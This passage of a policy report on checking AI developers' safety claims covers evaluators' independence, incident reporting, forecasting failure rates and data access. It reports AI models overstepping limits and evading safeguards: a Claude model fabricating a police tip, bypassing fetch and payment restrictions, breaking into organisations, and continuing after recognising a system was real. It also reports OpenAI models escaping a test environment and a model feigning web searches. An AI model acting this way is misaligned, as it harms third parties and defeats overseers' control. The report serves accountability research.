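| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
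| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| How long | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the evaluator may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
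| What the company may remove | Agreed categories, according to the announcement | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

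Evaluators are also paid in different ways. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic conceded when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

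Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's dependence on the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI decides whether to invite Transluce back, and for a small research group, a second invitation could matter more than a fee. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the six weeks. Transluce's best protection is its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

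Of the four organisations OpenAI chose, Goodfire has the role that looks least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers is poorly placed to tell the public whether OpenAI's reports are true.

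### How much can the company remove?

The first results from Anthropic show how much the right to remove information matters. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

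METR says Anthropic's right in that assessment covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. The two documents may refer to different agreements, but anyone judging METR's independence would want to know which terms will apply to its next report.

Anthropic's reason for removing the evidence is plausible. A competitor would want to know how a company speeds up its research, and an outsider needs the same information to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, and Reuters quotes no one who has found a way around it.

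METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's conclusion, much as they used to trust Anthropic's. Trusting METR instead is a real improvement only if METR is independent and competent.

Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. This guards against publishing a misunderstanding from a casual conversation, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken a damaging finding by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined.

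The companies can also end these arrangements, or never start them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism dates from September, before Anthropic published its terms, and the promise not to block reports answers part of it. But that promise does not commit Anthropic to letting the evaluators back in after a report.

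Government evaluators also depend on developers' permission. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it could not require Anthropic to let it test the model.

### Proposals for reform

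*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which auditors would use to state how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

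Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic seems to come closest to the second level, while Transluce's six weeks with one group of tests look more like the first. Their plan implies that no audit available today can rule out determined deception, so a company that kept a second set of logs might not be caught.

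The levels describe what an auditor can establish, but an auditor with excellent access could still soften its report to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from stricter auditing, although the paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

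Instead of paying auditors directly, each developer could pay a yearly levy into a pooled fund. A public body would then assign an auditor and pay it a fixed fee from the fund. The Gujarat experiment suggests that if this fee is too low, auditors will save money by skimping on measurements. In AI, computing time is a large part of the cost, and a test that allows 50 million tokens per task uses up to twenty times as many as one that allows 2.5 million. An underpaid auditor would be tempted to run the cheaper test, which is also more likely to make a model look safe.

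Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of US public companies. The Act did not change who hires the auditor. It also did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the US financial regulator argued for this, according to Duflo and colleagues. Copying the board's model would give AI auditing the rechecks used in Gujarat but not the random assignment of auditors.

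In comments on one developer's policy proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests the simpler route of using a government team. With only about five leading companies to assess, such a team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the government would have to compete with those companies for staff. It would also need a legal right to enter the companies, or a company could turn the team away, as Anthropic did with the British institute.

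Amodei moved closer to compulsory checks in November 2026, when the second part of the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed legislation that would require leading developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. Such a law would deal with the problem that companies can withdraw access, but it would do much less about leniency if each company still chose its own evaluator.

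### Would the Gujarat system work for AI?

A second auditor can repeat a pollution measurement, and could repeat an AI test too. A regulator could then pay a bonus when the two scores agree. But the most important conclusions in an AI audit are judgements. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. For such judgements, a bonus for agreement could reward auditors for guessing the popular answer.

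Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the word "audit" fits yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Cotra's objection is strong for overall verdicts on risk but much weaker for the many ordinary claims in a system card, such as which version of the model the company tested or how many runs it discarded. A regulator could start by rechecking these claims.

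The shortage of auditors is a more immediate obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted the new contracts than the researchers could use. Only a handful of organisations have comparable expertise in AI, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed a ban on evaluating two companies at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Under such a ban, four qualified organisations could cover only four of the accord's six signatories. Auditors would also have little reason to fear losing their accreditation, since a regulator could hardly do without one of the four.

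Giving more auditors deeper access would create more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A leaked model could do more harm than a misleading system card. This is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, as OpenAI does with Transluce, but it has no bearing on who should choose the evaluators.

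The best argument for letting companies choose their auditor is that an evaluator they trust may learn more. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could sample a chimney without the manager's trust. An evaluator of AI systems has to find out which of thousands of logs matter, and the quickest way is to ask the people who made them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. If a regulator sent the auditor, a company might route every answer through a lawyer.

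METR has also criticised the company that chose it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An October assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) was done under older terms, which let Anthropic veto a review outright. Even so, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, though they made minor changes after hearing from the company.

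This record is evidence that an evaluator won't always say what the company that chose it wants to hear. But METR has a reputation to lose and doesn't depend on audit fees, which may not be true of the firms that other companies hire under the accord. None of these reviews concluded that the risk was high, and nobody has yet seen how Anthropic or OpenAI would react to a finding that would delay a major release, which is when an evaluator's independence matters most.

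Regulators could combine the two systems. A company could keep an evaluator it trusts on its premises, and a public body could assign a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the work. The second evaluator would need less help from employees, because the first would already have found the relevant logs and tests. It would also need few staff, which matters because evaluation staff are scarce. But it would need a right to see the same records, which neither California's law nor New York's provides.

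## Can safety reports be checked against what happens later?

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly from records that the companies keep. An investigator can also use outcome-linked verification, which starts with an incident that someone outside the company recorded and checks whether the company reported it. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has used this method twice to check how fully American care providers report falls. Both times, the providers with the lowest published fall rates had left out the largest share of their falls.

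### The falls that nursing homes left out

Nursing homes regularly fill in a standard assessment of each resident, which includes any falls. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses these assessments to calculate the share of each home's residents who had a fall with a major injury, and publishes it on Care Compare, a website for people choosing a home. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must send CMS a discharge assessment that records any fall.

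*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compares these assessments with hospital bills. Investigators selected hospital admissions between July 2022 and June 2023 with diagnosis codes for both a fall and a major injury, such as a broken bone or bleeding around the brain. They then used each patient's Medicare number to look for a nursing home that had discharged the same person within a day of the admission. They found 42,236 such falls. In 18,369 of them (43%), the home's assessment recorded no fall with a major injury.

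Homes with the lowest published rates, up to 2%, had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that OIG found, while homes with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. One large home in New York had 13 of these falls and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had a five-star rating.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because any home that leaves out falls lowers its own rate. But the pattern still makes the published rates a poor guide for families, as miscoding does with hospitals' infection rates. OIG could not calculate the correct rates because the published ones also cover falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare.

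OIG had already tried the method on agencies that care for patients at home. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) covers 39,900 falls, 55% of which the agencies failed to report. The third of agencies with the lowest published fall rates failed to report 78% of falls, compared with 43% for the third with the highest rates. The investigators couldn't find the required assessment for another 5,757 falls. Counting those as unreported raises the overall share from 55% to 61%.

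At the time, an agency's fall rate affected neither its star rating nor its pay, so leaving out falls could gain it little more than a better figure on a website. Yet the agencies left out even more falls than the nursing homes did. OIG didn't investigate the reasons in either study. Carelessness probably explains some of the missing reports, since nursing homes missed 54% of falls among residents who stayed 100 days or less but only 27% among those who stayed longer, whom staff presumably knew better. For-profit homes missed 45% and government-owned homes 33%, which fits a financial motive but could also reflect fewer staff at the for-profit homes.

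CMS accepted OIG's recommendations. In November 2025 it published specifications for a new fall rate that also uses hospital bills, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). The experts who advised CMS had split evenly between two versions. One would use the bills only to correct the severity of falls a home had reported, and the other would also add falls the home had not reported. Under the narrower version, a home could keep a fall out of its rate by not reporting it. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027.

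### Who keeps the other record for AI?

A hospital records a broken hip so that Medicare will pay for the treatment. It might exaggerate how sick the patient is, but it gains nothing by protecting a nursing home's rating, and the home can't edit the bill. An investigator can match the bill to the home's records because both include a Medicare number and a date. Both also use the same definition of a major injury, so nobody has to decide whose fault the fall was.

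No single record does all of this for AI. There are several partial substitutes:

| Record | Who writes it | Why it might contradict the developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to a regulator | Usually the developer | It seldom will, because the same company wrote both | Whatever the developer hasn't noticed |
| Victim's records | The person or organisation harmed | The victim has no stake in the developer's scores | Which model was responsible, if any |
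| Security research | Outsiders looking for flaws | They gain money or reputation by finding one | How often the flaw causes trouble |
| Customer complaints | Users | They want the problem fixed | Failures that users don't notice |
| Sample of real conversations | The developer's systems, then a grader | Users chose the questions, not testers | Very rare failures |

A security researcher needs only one counterexample to refute a claim that safeguards always work, but refuting a claim about how often they fail requires counting both the failures and the attempts.

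Laws mostly rely on incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
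- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which is the closest the law comes to a hospital bill.

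The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

All these deadlines run from the day the developer learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Registers that collect public reports have a similar gap. They can make known incidents easier to find and compare, but they can't reveal one that nobody has disclosed. For example, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, appeared a month after Anthropic had disclosed the incidents.

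### How long an incident can stay hidden

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

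Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)) and published an account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

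So an independent record of the event had existed from the first day, but nobody could have used it to check Anthropic, because nothing in it suggested that an AI model was involved.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

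More serious incidents had stayed hidden for longer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a day it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Two of the organisations did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

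In one of these incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour before PyPI's security system removed it. PyPI had evidence of a harmful upload but could not match it to a test at Anthropic. AI agents could carry an equivalent of the Medicare number, such as a label that they attach to every form and upload and that the developer also logs. A model or a criminal could leave the label off, but labels would still help with accidents like these.

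Even Anthropic's search of its own logs missed a break-in from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is far more thorough than waiting for victims to complain, but the result is still a self-report because Anthropic searched its own records with its own model.

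SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report any of this, because the company describes no death, injury or catastrophe. The EU's five-day rule might cover the break-ins if they count as serious cybersecurity breaches. Rep. Casar also asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In a follow-up letter published on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not addressed the question or released the logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Without that number and the total number of runs, outsiders have a list of incidents but cannot calculate a rate to compare with a system card.

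### Comparing a forecast with real use

OpenAI has tested whether it can forecast how often a model will misbehave after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about what it had done. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model the same way. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

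When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's older tests also covered, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

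The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. OpenAI published this error, which few companies could do because few have published such a precise forecast. OpenAI now uses these simulations in its safety review before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

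A numerical forecast can be proved wrong. Suppose a system card reports one failure per 100,000 conversations, and an auditor later examines a million random conversations. If the claim is right, the auditor should find about 10 failures, give or take three or so. Sixteen or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is grounds for suspicion. Forty or more would occur less than once in a trillion such samples, which would refute the claim.

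Sample size matters a great deal. If the auditor examined only 100,000 conversations, they would find on average one failure from an honest developer and four from a developer whose true failure rate was four times the reported rate. An auditor who objected at four or more failures would rarely accuse the honest developer, but would miss the underreporting 43% of the time.

Grading errors can also invalidate the comparison. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 20,000, it will produce 50 false alarms per million conversations, more than the 40 failures that would have refuted the claim. People need to read every flagged conversation before anyone makes an accusation. This is manageable when there are fewer than a hundred.

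Failures that the graders miss are harder to catch. OpenAI's graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, so a type of deception they never recognise would be missing from both figures, and the two would still agree. An outside grader would fix part of this problem. Users' reactions could also help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to detect and diagnose unknown failures from how people respond. But this method could miss calculator hacking, because users who are fooled by it have no reason to complain.

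The sample also excludes business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These are some of the places where a serious failure could do the most damage. Outsiders would need access to usage records to build a more complete sample.

Developers could also game forecasts by predicting too many failures. A company that predicts 100 failures per 100,000 conversations and has 10 won't look dishonest. Regulators should therefore decide which safeguards a company needs at release using the same forecast it will later have to defend. Inflating the forecast would then make the release more expensive, and a company that lowered it to save money would risk being proved wrong later.

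### What a clean record proves

When testers find no failures, they still can't report a failure rate of zero. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of a clean record over n tests drops to 5% when np is about 3, where p is the failure rate. So a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. The same rule applies to the 59 clean checks that rule out a 5% share of false claims in a system card, since 3 ÷ 59 is about 5%.

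After 1,000 tests with no failures, a model's true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. After a million conversations with no failures, it could still be 3 in a million. If people hold a billion conversations with the model each month (an invented figure), that rate would mean 3,000 failures a month. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use, so they don't hold if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

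Checking for rare catastrophic failures takes an impractical number of conversations. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations, an auditor would need about 30 million in which it never happens. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that rare. The failure would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the simulation.

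Waiting for real disasters is no better. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe, but the true chance is 10%. The first year would still have a 90% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the developer would appear to be right. It would take almost 30 years without a catastrophe to rule out the 10% figure with 95% confidence, and no model stays in use that long.

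An auditor can count the steps that come before a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. Nobody can measure how often a model leads to a biological attack, but an auditor could measure how often it gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question despite its safeguards. This wouldn't show whether the answers would help an attacker, so a report that depends on that judgement would remain largely untested.

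### When the model or its users have changed

An AI developer's forecast of its model's failure rate is harder to check than a nursing home's report of whether a resident broke a hip. The failure rate can change from week to week as the developer adjusts the model's instructions and safeguards and people find new uses for it. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. A developer whose forecast is wrong can therefore blame a change in how people used the model, and that explanation may be correct.

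Researchers can partly test the excuse that users changed by giving the same model both the old conversations behind the forecast and the new ones from after release. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the change in conversations shifted no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so it could explain only a small part of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that didn't work the same way. This test requires the developer to keep the released model and a dated log of every change to it.

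If a developer warns that its model could help with biological weapons and adds strong safeguards, the warning may have been correct even if no attack follows, because the safeguards may have prevented one. A year without an attack can also make a reassuring report look correct, when there may have been no attack simply because nobody tried. To be checkable, a report has to forecast something that will happen often enough to count, and give its expected rate with the safeguards that the developer will actually use.

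People can also agree on what happened but disagree about the cause. Anthropic considers its July break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and a misconfiguration made this false. That is a reasonable reading of most of the runs, but in all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and didn't stop. If the system card had promised that the model "respects the limits of its task", people could disagree about whether these runs broke the promise. OIG avoided such disputes because it never asked why a resident fell. A developer could likewise report how often a model gains access to a system outside the test, whatever the cause.

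### Making it safe to report

Anthropic searched its logs, told the police and published the result, and then had a week of bad headlines. A company that never searched would have avoided them. If regulators punish companies for the incidents they report, or buyers treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, the companies that search hardest for incidents will suffer most.

The calculation resembles the one for audits. If reporting an incident costs a company c, and a company that hides one has a probability q of discovery and a penalty F, reporting is cheaper only if

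c < q × F

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million also applies to failing to report a critical incident. If outsiders discover one hidden incident in 20, the expected penalty for hiding one is at most $50,000, so hiding is cheaper whenever a report would cost the company more than that in lost business, legal fees and embarrassment. A regulator can raise the chance of discovery and the fine, or it can lower the cost of reporting by protecting those who report.

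Aviation lowers c. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976.

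NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before it shares what it has learned. The FAA does not use a report to punish people unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed a report within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years.

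Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed its own. If Anthropic had noticed its earliest break-in when it happened in January, and the other developers had received a confidential warning, they might all have checked their test environments months sooner.

Aviation's protected reporting system would need changes to work for AI. There are so few leading developers that removing a company's name from a report would often fail to hide its identity. Protection should cover near misses and unintended actions that a developer reports promptly, but not false statements in a system card or incidents that the company knew about and concealed. The number of voluntary reports also couldn't be used to check a reported failure rate. A rise can mean that a system has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report problems, and aviation officials can't tell which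 from the count alone. Protected reporting is good for learning about hazards, but a regulator would still need sampled conversations or victims' records to check the figures.

Liability does not depend on anyone volunteering a report. If a developer has to compensate the people its model harms, the victims have a reason to keep records and bring them to court, and a judge can order the company to hand over its logs. The payment also grows with the harm, unlike SB 53's fine. But a victim has to know about the harm and be able to trace it to a model. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July did not meet both conditions, and neither did the Philadelphia police. Fear of lawsuits may also lead a company's lawyers to discourage staff from writing down near misses.

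An insurer is closer to the position of the hospital in OIG's studies. It pays the claims, so it wants an accurate record of losses and has reason to doubt a customer that describes itself as safe. If a developer reports a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage, a premium that just covers the risk is $10 million a year. If claims across the industry suggest 3%, the insurer will want $30 million, and it may refuse to pay out if the developer lied on its application. This works for common, moderate losses, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's data. The insurer's records have gaps too, because policyholders sometimes pay for small losses themselves to keep their premiums down. Insurers also have no past claims for pricing the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address, and they usually cap what they will pay for them.

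## What can outsiders verify when they are given the data?

OIG found the missing falls because it could see both the nursing homes' assessments and the hospitals' bills. Outsiders can check far more of a report when they have third-party data access, which means they can use the records, logs or models behind the report to work out the result themselves. Medicare has given researchers this kind of access for years. AI developers give it to a few evaluators they choose.

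### How Medicare opens its records

Economists such as Geruso and Layton used data that Medicare makes available for research to find upcoding. CMS's *Data Available to Researchers* describes two kinds of file. One leaves out direct identifiers such as names, and researchers can usually get it within three weeks. The other can identify individual patients, and getting it takes three to five months. For both kinds, researchers must describe the study, sign a data use agreement and pay a fee.

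Most researchers who use the identifiable files work inside a secure computing environment that CMS runs. Access for one person costs at least $35,000 for the first year and $23,000 for each later year, according to CMS's *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (2026). The fee also covers storage and three reviews a week of the results the team wants to take out. Researchers must also tell CMS every year what they have published from the data, according to ResDAC's *Updated Security Requirements*.

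COGR, an association of research universities, objected in 2024 to a plan to confine all such work to this environment, arguing that it would limit researchers' ability to link data and use analytical tools. Limits on linking matter because some gaming, such as leaving out falls, can be detected only by linking two sets of records.

The system has costs, but its great strength is that the government holds the data and decides who may use it. An insurer therefore cannot deny the data to an economist who suspects the insurer of upcoding.

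### What payroll records showed about nursing homes

Until April 2018, Medicare rated nursing homes' staffing from the homes' own unverified reports, which covered the two weeks before an inspection. Homes could sometimes anticipate an inspection and bring in extra staff. Medicare then switched to daily payroll records. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two methods at more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the payroll method, with an average decrease of 12%.

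A study by Fangli Geng and colleagues also found that 70% of homes had reported more staff than their payroll records showed, and that the gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. A spokesman for the industry objected that the two methods measured different things. The payroll system, for example, deducts a half-hour meal break from each shift and may miss overtime by salaried staff.

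This objection is partly right. Half an hour is about 6% of an eight-hour shift, so if the old reports counted meal breaks, the deduction alone could explain half of the average drop. But the deduction can't explain why staffing rises and falls within the payroll data, where the same rules apply every day. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38% lower for registered nurses, a difference the old two-week averages had hidden.

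Staffing also rose when inspectors came. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of assistants' work on the peak day. Both returned to normal, or slightly below it, the day after the inspection ended. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients on the peak day and sent more of them to hospital for short stays, which left more staff for each remaining patient.

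Even so, the inspection ratings were informative. Chen and Dillender used patients' distance from highly rated homes to account for sicker people choosing different homes. They estimated that a stay in a highly rated home reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. If most homes exaggerate by a similar amount, the ratings can still rank them fairly well while making all of them look better than they are. A fairly good ranking is less reassuring for AI, because a developer's safety framework usually compares a model with a fixed limit, not with other models.

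Daily records also let researchers study what nursing homes did between inspections. Inspections come about once a year, so a home that has just been inspected can expect several months without another. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes cut back after an inspection and made more effort as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same cycle. The paper's model suggests that the threat of inspection saves about 850 lives a year, and that making the timing unpredictable would save about 12% more, or roughly 100 lives, with the same number of inspections.

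Payroll data also has errors, and nursing homes still submit it themselves. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) estimates that homes lacked support for about 5% of the registered-nurse hours they reported in March 2024. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit homes, notes that the auditors also found hours that nurses had worked but homes had not reported.

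But an auditor can check payroll data against the wages a nursing home paid. The home uses the same records to pay its staff, so it would have to invent wages to invent a nurse, and a nurse whose hours were left out would have reason to complain. A record that someone needs for another purpose is harder to falsify than a form that exists only for the regulator.

For AI, the closest thing to a payroll is probably the record of computing time. Suppose one run of a safety test takes 100 hours on a chip, and the system card describes one run, but the company's records show 1,000 hours for that test. The auditor can ask about the other 900, which might be nine unpublished runs or innocent debugging. An invoice from a cloud company would be better evidence than the developer's own logs, but a developer that owns its data centres won't have one.

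### What each kind of access reveals in AI

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal workings. Evaluators may also receive documents and logs, which can be more useful than the model itself for checking whether a company reported honestly.

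| What the outsider gets | Gaming it can expose | Gaming it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | A score that came from a different version | Understated abilities that the safeguards hide |
| The model without safeguards | Refusals that the developer counted as inability | Unfavourable runs that the developer discarded |
| Test logs and transcripts | Publishing the best of ten runs | Runs that someone kept out of the logs |
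| Weights and training records | Training on the test questions | A limit that the company moved after seeing the score |
| Internal documents and staff | A limit moved to fit the score | Concealment by the people who keep the documents |

Access to the public model is the easiest to get, since anything more requires the developer's cooperation, but it is also the least informative. Limits on how fast users can send questions may prevent an evaluator from collecting enough answers, and the evaluator can only start after the company has released the model. Yet regulators who investigate after an incident usually have only this kind of access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

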